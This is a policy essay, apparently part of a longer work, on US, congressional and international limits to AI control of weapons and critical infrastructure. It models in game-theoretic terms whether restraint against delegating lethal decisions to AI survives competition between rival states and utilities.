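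Polling during the dispute found that most Americans wanted a person to make the final decision on lethal force, but this did not protect Anthropic, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This condition may rarely apply, because Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has no general rule that a human must be in the loop.

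OpenAI also said that, as a technical safeguard, its models would run only in data centres, so nobody could install them on a drone. This probably restricts some weapons more than the contract's wording does, since a drone that loses its radio link can't use a model in a data centre. But it wouldn't prevent a model from sending orders to drones that stay connected.

### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

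Directive 3000.09 lets the department build autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. If the Army wants a drone that will search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. They check that the design meets the directive's rules on human judgment and on limits of time and area, and that the testing plan is realistic. Lawyers make a preliminary check that the weapon would be lawful.

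The drone needs a second approval before it enters service. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. By then its sponsors must have test results, trained operators and controls that those operators can readily understand. The drone also needs a full legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons, certain supervised defences, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a drone that jams radios, are exempt from the senior review. The exemption for jamming drones is consistent with the nine-country survey, in which people rated them about as highly as software that reads satellite images. Targeting software that sends recommendations to an officer also falls outside the review, however many strikes result from it.

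The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. A waiver makes sense if troops are dying for lack of a weapon, but urgent needs tend to arise in wartime, when mistakes are also likely to kill the most people. The Pentagon doesn't publish the results of its reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever stopped a weapon.

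The deputy secretary also signed the 2023 edition of the directive, and the department does not need a vote in Congress to carry out the update that the president ordered in 2026. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive to its defence committees within 30 days, which gives lawmakers a chance to protest a change but no power to block it.

### Guidelines for all military AI

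The department's "Responsible AI" guidelines, which grew out of ethical principles it adopted in 2020, cover much more than weapons and apply to AI that advises as well as AI that acts. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the government for Congress, examined how well the department was following the guidelines. A 2022 plan had divided the work into 64 tasks, such as developing tools and assigning staff. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

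GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for four projects said that none of the project's requirements matched the guidelines' main tenets, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Eisner (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects included weapons, including systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

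Ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are across all 378. A project could also be safe without requirements that matched the tenets, if its engineers tested it well for other reasons. But the office in charge had too few staff to check. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That was one person for every 126 reported uses.

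The department had also moved its chief AI officer down the hierarchy in August 2025. The officer had reported to the deputy secretary but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to develop new technology. That may speed up adoption, but it gives someone worried about a project less access to the people who could stop it.

Hegseth then changed what the guidelines meant. His AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 said that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department could now cite guidelines that had restrained it as a reason to reject restrictions from suppliers such as Anthropic.

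GAO recommended that the chief AI officer fill the gaps in the workforce and set clear roles and regular meetings for the forum on Responsible AI. It can't compel the department to act, so it also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. GAO's proposals would make the guidelines easier to follow, but none would let the oversight office halt a project that didn't comply with the guidelines.

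### The Senate committee's rules

A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, with new rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reports that the rules came largely from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly also requires that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as a way to keep authority over lethal force with people.

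The draft would turn the directive's review into law and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. Systems would also have to log the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A new database would record failures, near misses and unintended behaviour.

These conditions could rule out some weapons that the directive allows. Nobody could recall the TASM anti-ship missile of the 1980s once it began searching for a ship, so a strict reading of the draft would seem to exclude a similar missile today. A looser reading might count the decision to launch it as supervision. Pentagon lawyers would be the first to choose between those readings.

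The record-keeping rule could also apply to advisory systems, if the final text covers software that proposes targets to an officer. If such a rule had been in force before the strike on the school in Minab, investigators would have had a record of what the software recommended and the data it used. The record would not have prevented the children's deaths, but it might have settled the dispute over AI's part in them much sooner.

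The committee accepted the use of AI in combat, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposing a new command for robotic and autonomous forces. It also left the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, although the department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. With too little money, the office would have to approve weapons on weak evidence or delay them, and commanders who wanted the weapons quickly would press for approval.

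The defence bill seemed a good way to enact these rules because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July, however, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, even though senior Democrats had written its rules on AI. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had still not passed one. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

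According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the final text was due within days as of 4 December, and party leaders had agreed to add restrictions on chip sales to China. The rules on autonomous weapons will take effect only if that text includes them and the president signs it. If they become law, a later Congress could repeal them only if both chambers and the president agreed, or if two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

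### The Geneva review conference

Even a strong American law would not bind Russia or China. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

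The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia held it up that day by blocking the agenda. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, had counted 98 states in favour of them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then changed in closed meetings.

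| When | What the proposal would have states do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Possibly "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
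| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The last version became the outcome. It doesn't specify what the instrument should contain or whether it will be binding, and Russia or the United States can veto any later attempt to make it binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but the successive drafts support his view that the majority gave up nearly everything it asked for.

Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. In earlier rounds, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The United States has long made a similar argument, adding that a ban would be premature and that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

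Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But it doesn't specify how much human judgment an attack requires, or whether that judgment can come hours beforehand. Scholars such as Asaro and Filler draw opposite conclusions from the same rules, so a treaty could settle the dispute even if it added no new principle. The American argument about precision works better against a total ban than against rules on testing, supervision and the choice of targets.

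Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty took about a year to negotiate because nobody had a veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also lose the members most likely to need them, although it could still discourage companies and armies in the remaining countries from building or using them.

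### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November, the final night of the Geneva conference, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. Reuters reports that he described this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The agreement goes beyond Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons.

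Bessent's wording doesn't specify which decisions count or what it means to involve a human. An officer is involved whether they approve each target, have 30 seconds to cancel an attack, or send a drone to search a valley and leave it unsupervised. China and the United States could each field weapons with any of these levels of human involvement and say that they were keeping the agreement.

Compliance would be hard to verify even with a precise definition. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could allow a drone that previously waited for approval to attack without it. The two leaders could also abandon a political understanding as quickly as they reached it. It may be most useful as a starting point from which officials could work out definitions and ways to report accidents.

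### Which limits reach advice

Most of these limits concern weapons that act, and the exceptions are weak or uncertain.

| Limit | Effect on AI control | Effect on AI advice | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's 2018 principles | Ruled out AI for weapons | Ruled out some surveillance; Google also left Maven | Google's leaders, who did so in 2025 |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Ban lethal autonomous warfare | Ban mass surveillance of Americans, but allow help with targeting | Anthropic; a customer can also change supplier |
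| Directive 3000.09 | Requires senior approval for some weapons | None | The deputy secretary, by waiver or revision |
| Responsible AI guidelines | Set general standards | Set the same standards | The defence secretary |
| Senate committee's draft | Would require supervision and a way to stop the system | Might require records of targeting advice | Congress and the president, once it is law |
| Geneva mandate | None yet | None yet | Any member can block a binding result |
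| Trump–Xi agreement | Depends on what "involve" means | Unclear | Either leader |

A single official can waive or rewrite the American military rules already in force. A statute and a binding treaty, the proposals that would be hardest to reverse, are not yet in force, partly because they need the consent of so many people. For now, opponents of autonomous weapons therefore depend on officials to restrain themselves.

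The directive still offers some protection, because a deputy secretary who waives a review has to sign the waiver and may have to defend it if the weapon kills the wrong people. But an army can speed up an advisory system from 300 recommendations a day to 3,000 without triggering the directive's review, so nobody needs to sign a waiver. There are also few people to enforce the guidelines that do apply.

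At least in Europe, the law protects infrastructure more broadly than military systems, because the EU's AI Act can cover advisory software and no single minister can waive it. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it will not require an army to oversee software that recommends buildings to bomb.

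## Whether resistance survives competition

Officials can waive or rewrite most of the current limits on AI control of weapons, and fear of falling behind a rival gives them a reason to do so. The argument that resistance will erode has four premises:

1. Delegating decisions to machines is faster or cheaper than leaving them to people.
2. Rivals will delegate.
3. Falling behind a rival costs more than the accidents that delegation causes.
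4. People who object can restrain only their own side.

If all four hold, a government that dislikes autonomous weapons will probably build them anyway. Many people in American defence reason this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on these weapons, some military leaders think the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI.

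### A model with two rivals

Suppose two states each choose between restraint, which leaves decisions to people, and delegation, which gives them to AI. If both show restraint, each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains an advantage g but faces expected harm c from accidents, so it gets g − c. The other state loses l, which represents the competitive pressure on a state that holds back alone. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each gets −c.

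A state does better by delegating against a restrained rival if c is less than g, and against a delegating rival if c is less than l. Here are one state's payoffs when g = 1 and l = 2.

| This state | Its rival | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 | c = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrains | Restrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegates | Restrains | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Restrains | Delegates | −2 | −2 | −2 |
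| Delegates | Delegates | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

When c is 0.5, each state does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both states delegate and each gets −0.5, although each would have gotten 0 if neither had delegated.

When c is 1.5, a state should restrain itself if its rival does and delegate if its rival delegates. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, so the choice depends on trust. If the rival delegates with probability p, the expected payoff is −2p for restraint and (1 − p) − 1.5, or −0.5 − p, for delegation. Restraint is better as long as p is below 50 percent. In general, when c lies between g and l, the threshold is (c − g)/(l − g). With the same g and l, lowering c to 1.1 would reduce the threshold to 10 percent, so a slight suspicion would be enough to end restraint.

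When c is 2.5, restraint is best even against a rival that delegates, because the accidents would cost more than the disadvantage.

The erosion argument is therefore weaker than it looks. Its third premise is true when c is 1.5, because a state loses 2 by falling behind, but restraint can still last if each state trusts the other. Assurance, such as inspections or shared accident reports, could then preserve restraint. When c is 0.5, trust alone would not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by delegating.

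### What changes the numbers

The advantage g grows when machines react faster than people, keep working without a radio link or let one operator direct many weapons. The loss l depends on what else a state can do. A nuclear-armed state with hidden submarines can wait before retaliating, but a warship under missile attack has to respond immediately. The accident cost c depends on how often machines fail, how much harm each failure does and who bears that harm.

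Leaders may ignore harm to people who can't vote them out. If c is really 1.5, but half of it is harm to foreign civilians whom the leaders disregard, they will act as if c were 0.75. This turns a situation in which trust could have preserved restraint into a prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals may also weigh the same accidents differently. ABC 17 News reports that some potential American adversaries care much less about avoiding civilian casualties. Suppose c is 0.5 for a careless state and 1.5 for a careful one. The careless state delegates whatever the other does, and the careful state follows because delegating gives it −1.5 and holding back gives it −2. If the careful state's c were 2.5, it would hold back and accept the −2.

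Accidents might also be worse when both sides delegate, because one side's machines could trigger a reaction from the other's. If c is 0.5 for a state that delegates alone but 2.5 for each state when both delegate, each wants to delegate only if the other does not. Each then has a reason to delegate first and make that choice hard to reverse, hoping the other will back down.

Repeating the choice can give states more reason for restraint. Suppose they choose every year, with c at 0.5, and a state that discovers cheating responds by delegating permanently. A state that cheats gains 0.5 a year until its rival notices and loses 0.5 a year afterwards. If the rival notices after one year, the cheat has lost its gain by the end of the second year. If the rival takes three years, the cheat stays ahead until the end of the sixth. Rivals are likely to be slow to detect cheating with autonomous weapons,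 since inspectors can't see a change in a drone's software.

### When an adversary has the weapons

Competition could also weaken public opposition. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested this with two survey experiments in the United States. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops.

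Horowitz put the finding more strongly in a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He said that once adversaries were developing and deploying the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away".

Resistance does not go away for everyone. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out that 48 percent of Horowitz's respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them when the question gave no context. Even when the question presented the weapons as necessary and effective, she added, 50 percent strongly opposed them. Because the second opposition figure is higher, the two probably come from different questions and can't measure a change. But they show that a large group opposed the weapons even when the description was favourable.

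Carpenter's main objection was that Horowitz tested mostly reasons to support the weapons. No version of his question described a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians. He replied on the Duck of Minerva blog that her earlier survey had already established opposition, so he wanted to learn what might reduce it. He expected that describing a worse weapon would increase opposition. His experiments show that a government can gain support by pointing to a rival, but they don't show what happens when critics respond.

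In Carpenter's earlier survey, which asked people to explain their views in their own words, most supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons. This suggests that news of an enemy's autonomous weapons would most easily persuade people who are concerned about protecting their own forces, since it does not address moral objections.

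Later evidence also suggests that rivalry matters, though less decisively than Horowitz's remark implies. In a 2018 online poll by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, 30 percent of respondents thought the United States should develop AI for warfare. The share rose to 45 percent if adversaries were already doing so. In the nine-country survey, people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues think this may reflect a sense of strategic necessity.

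The type of enemy made no significant difference in the four-country experiment by Rosendorf and his co-authors. This does not contradict Horowitz's result, because they did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons. People may care less about who the enemy is than about being at a disadvantage.

None of this research compares autonomous weapons with AI that only recommends targets. An adversary's progress might increase support for both by the same amount, in which case the gap in opposition between them would not change.

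### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test, because both armies have strong reasons to use whatever works. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching live video from its camera. The pilot often loses control just before the drone reaches its target, because jammers can drown out the radio link and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends.

Engineers responded by adding a computer that can finish the attack. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the drone then follows the vehicle's image for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would reduce the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to about 1.3.

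People still decide where to send the drone and what it should attack, so it is only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, and at about level 5 on the ten-step scale. But the pilot can no longer change their mind during the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. In that time, a soldier could raise his hands or a civilian car could pull up beside the target.

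Operation Spiderweb, an example Tan uses in discussing the two categories, shows how autonomy can extend to earlier stages of an attack. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several airfields. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route. Those drones were autonomous only if people had left them to find a type of bomber instead of choosing the individual aircraft beforehand. Even finding the bombers would have required little judgment, because large bombers parked at a military airfield are distinctive and rarely have civilians around them.

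Weapons that could resist jamming had an advantage in the war, but autonomy was only one way to resist it. Both armies also fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, and radio jammers can't affect it, so the pilot keeps control until impact. It adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, but thousands of crews have accepted these drawbacks.

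Fibre-optic control helps less with a shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs one. An army that wanted one pilot to attack with 20 drones at once would have to let the drones do more of the flying and, eventually, choose more of the targets. The pressure to delegate may therefore grow as drones become cheaper than their pilots.

### The June 2026 order

The second premise appears in official American policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses competitors of deploying autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the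 White House that the agencies are moving too slowly.

Most of the order concerns AI purchasing, computing power and staffing, and it applies to AI used for advice as well as AI used for control. It gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the order also replaces a Biden administration national security memorandum and revokes some of that memorandum's restrictions.

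Under the order, commanders must remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law, and the technology must be reliable and controllable. The order does not direct commanders to remove people from decisions about force. But the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A weapon that an officer can watch and stop would meet that definition even if the officer approved none of its attacks.

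The order gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a new review every year. Annual reviews make sense for a fast-changing technology, but they also give officials a regular chance to relax the rules, and a rival's latest weapon would be an obvious reason to do so.

Under the fourth premise, objectors can restrain only their own side. The order makes even that harder for companies. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or block the use of AI that American forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The order extends the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic to other suppliers.

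### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if lawmakers don't act.

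Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mainly to build and maintain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons, such as drones and other robots, and to make them more expensive for the enemy to fight than for the United States to use. Unmanned weapons are not necessarily autonomous. For example, people on the ground flew the Predator drones and decided when to fire. An autonomous weapon can also be part of a crewed ship or aircraft, and the Department of Defense directive covers autonomous functions in armed vehicles whether their operators are aboard or far away.

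The new command is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon has decided to let machines choose targets, though its size could create pressure to let them. If the command wanted to keep 10,000 drones in the air around the clock with one pilot each, it would need 30,000 pilots working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for days off. One pilot for every ten drones would reduce that to 3,000, but each drone would get only a tenth of a pilot's attention.

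Hegseth has also tried to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo of 28 September requires reviewers to treat delays in these approvals as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo also asks officials to shorten the security approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks.

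Delay can be dangerous when a drone is approaching a base. But reviewers now have to justify every week of delay, so they may find it safer to approve a doubtful system than to ask for another test. Most of these counter-drone weapons attack objects rather than people, so they raise few moral objections. If the Pentagon applied the same rule to drones that hunt people, it would weaken the organisational checks that opponents of such drones rely on.

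### Commanders, bureaucracies and human judgment

Commanders have their own reasons to resist an unreliable weapon, even if a rival uses one. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill their own soldiers, and a weapon that behaves unpredictably makes a battle harder to plan. Corn, a law professor quoted by ABC 17 News, named predictability and control as the biggest concerns and said users need confidence that a system will stay within the law. Commanders can react strongly, as the Air Force did when it took away Patriot crews' authority to fire during the invasion of Iraq.

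In the model, armed forces therefore bear some of c themselves, which should make them more careful than if only foreign civilians were at risk. But the objection disappears once the weapon works well enough, and it weakens when an army is losing, because a commander who expects to be overrun may accept a weapon that fails one time in five.

Slow organisations are another obstacle. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, described a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Experts told him that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles. But Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said the department was still struggling to adopt the previous generation of machine learning. According to later news reports, the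 programme had delivered hundreds of vehicles by August 2025.

Bureaucratic delay gives opponents of delegation time, but it is different from resistance to delegation. A department that takes three years to approve a radio frequency will delay an AI adviser as well as an autonomous weapon. Hegseth's changes target this kind of delay. If they succeed, only people who object to delegation will still be holding it back.

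Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay offer a different counterargument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, the things prediction depends on become more valuable, including good data and human judgment about what matters. AI can estimate how likely a truck is to be carrying a missile launcher, but someone has to decide how bad it would be to destroy a family's truck by mistake.

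Suppose destroying a launcher counts as a gain of 1 and hitting a civilian truck as a loss of 9. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is a launcher is above 90 percent. If the loss is 99, the chance must be above 99 percent. When software can assess 1,000 trucks a day, the person who sets the size of that loss influences 1,000 decisions a day.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument shows that armies will still need human judgment, but not that a person has to approve each attack. A commander could make the judgment in the morning and let machines apply it all day. The argument is strongest where the right judgment depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance, such as a ceasefire that may begin that afternoon. It is weaker for a narrow task like shooting down missiles, where armed forces have long given machines their instructions beforehand.

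Two professors at the Army War College think human approval of AI recommendations will fail under pressure. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras compare officers in a fast war to workers on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The officers can't keep up, so they may approve recommendations in batches, accept them without checking, or change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them.

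Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues instead that human judgment remained central to targeting in the war with Iran. Both accounts could be right about different parts of the war, since people can choose the aims and rank the targets while giving each AI recommendation very little attention.

Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal machines acting without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their argument is persuasive when an enemy sets the pace, as with a massed missile attack. But the United States and Israel set the pace of their first strikes on Iran, and they could have attacked fewer targets. Commanders who want careful review can often make time for it by accepting a slower campaign. If they refuse, the pressure to act quickly comes partly from competition and partly from their own plans.

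### Utilities with and without rivals

Customers of a regulated electricity or water company usually cannot switch supplier, even if a neighbouring company gives AI control of its network and theirs does not, so l is close to zero. In the model, a company with l at zero never needs to follow a neighbour that delegates, provided accidents harm it. It also has no reason to delegate first unless g is greater than c.

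Regulation also tends to keep g small. In much of the United States, regulators set prices that cover a utility's approved costs plus a return on its investments. A utility that saves money on staff may keep the savings until the next price review, when they are passed on to customers through lower bills. A manager who delegates control therefore risks a disaster while they are in charge in return for a temporary gain.

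The savings from removing control-room staff are also modest. Staffing one desk around the clock takes five or six people, allowing for holidays and training. Suppose a utility has five such desks and employs 27 people at $150,000 each, or about $4 million a year. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. If AI control raised the annual chance of a $6 billion blackout by more than about one in 1,500, the expected damage would exceed the savings.

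That calculation counts the cost to society as a whole. If the utility had to pay only 5 percent of the damage, or $300 million, it could save money even if AI control raised the yearly chance of a blackout by one percentage point. The decision depends on who bears the harm, as it does for leaders who ignore foreign casualties. Rules that make utilities pay more for blackouts would give them a stronger reason to keep people in control or choose a safer controller.

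Staff shortages may push small utilities toward AI more than savings do. Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 3,300 people, and some depend on one or two operators. If an operator retires and nobody applies for the job, the town may have to choose between more automatic control and a plant that someone visits once a day. Residents who would rather have a person in charge might accept AI because nobody is available.

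Regulators can also create competition between monopolies. The water regulator in England and Wales compares companies' costs when it decides how much they may recover from customers. If several companies cut their costs by delegating control to AI, the others might have to do the same or lose money. The regulator could reduce this pressure by treating some human oversight as a necessary cost rather than as inefficiency.

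Other parts of infrastructure, such as power stations, batteries and mobile networks, already compete for business, so l is higher for their owners. Australia's main electricity market has set prices every five minutes since 2021. A trader who approved every change in a battery's output would struggle to compete with software that could respond to each price. Competition probably helps explain why owners have delegated battery trading to AI while national grids still use it mostly for advice.

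Even a monopoly faces competitive pressure from cyberattackers. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, attackers used malicious software that could operate breakers automatically, and part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour.

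If an attack takes two minutes and an engineer needs ten to understand the alarm, human approval will come too late. This is a good reason to let software block a suspicious connection immediately, since an engineer can restore it afterwards, but a weaker reason to let AI disconnect power lines, because an attacker could fake an intrusion to make the AI cause a blackout. Automatic shutdown also does harm when the attack is real. In 2021, the American company Colonial Pipeline closed its main fuel pipeline for several days after criminals attacked its business computers, although they had not taken control of the pipeline.

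Faster attacks may therefore push utilities to delegate parts of their cyber defence to AI while leaving people in charge of the grid. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid also gives them a reason to keep staff who can work without computers. A utility that replaced those workers with AI would save money in an ordinary year, but it might have nobody to send to the substations if attackers took over the controls.
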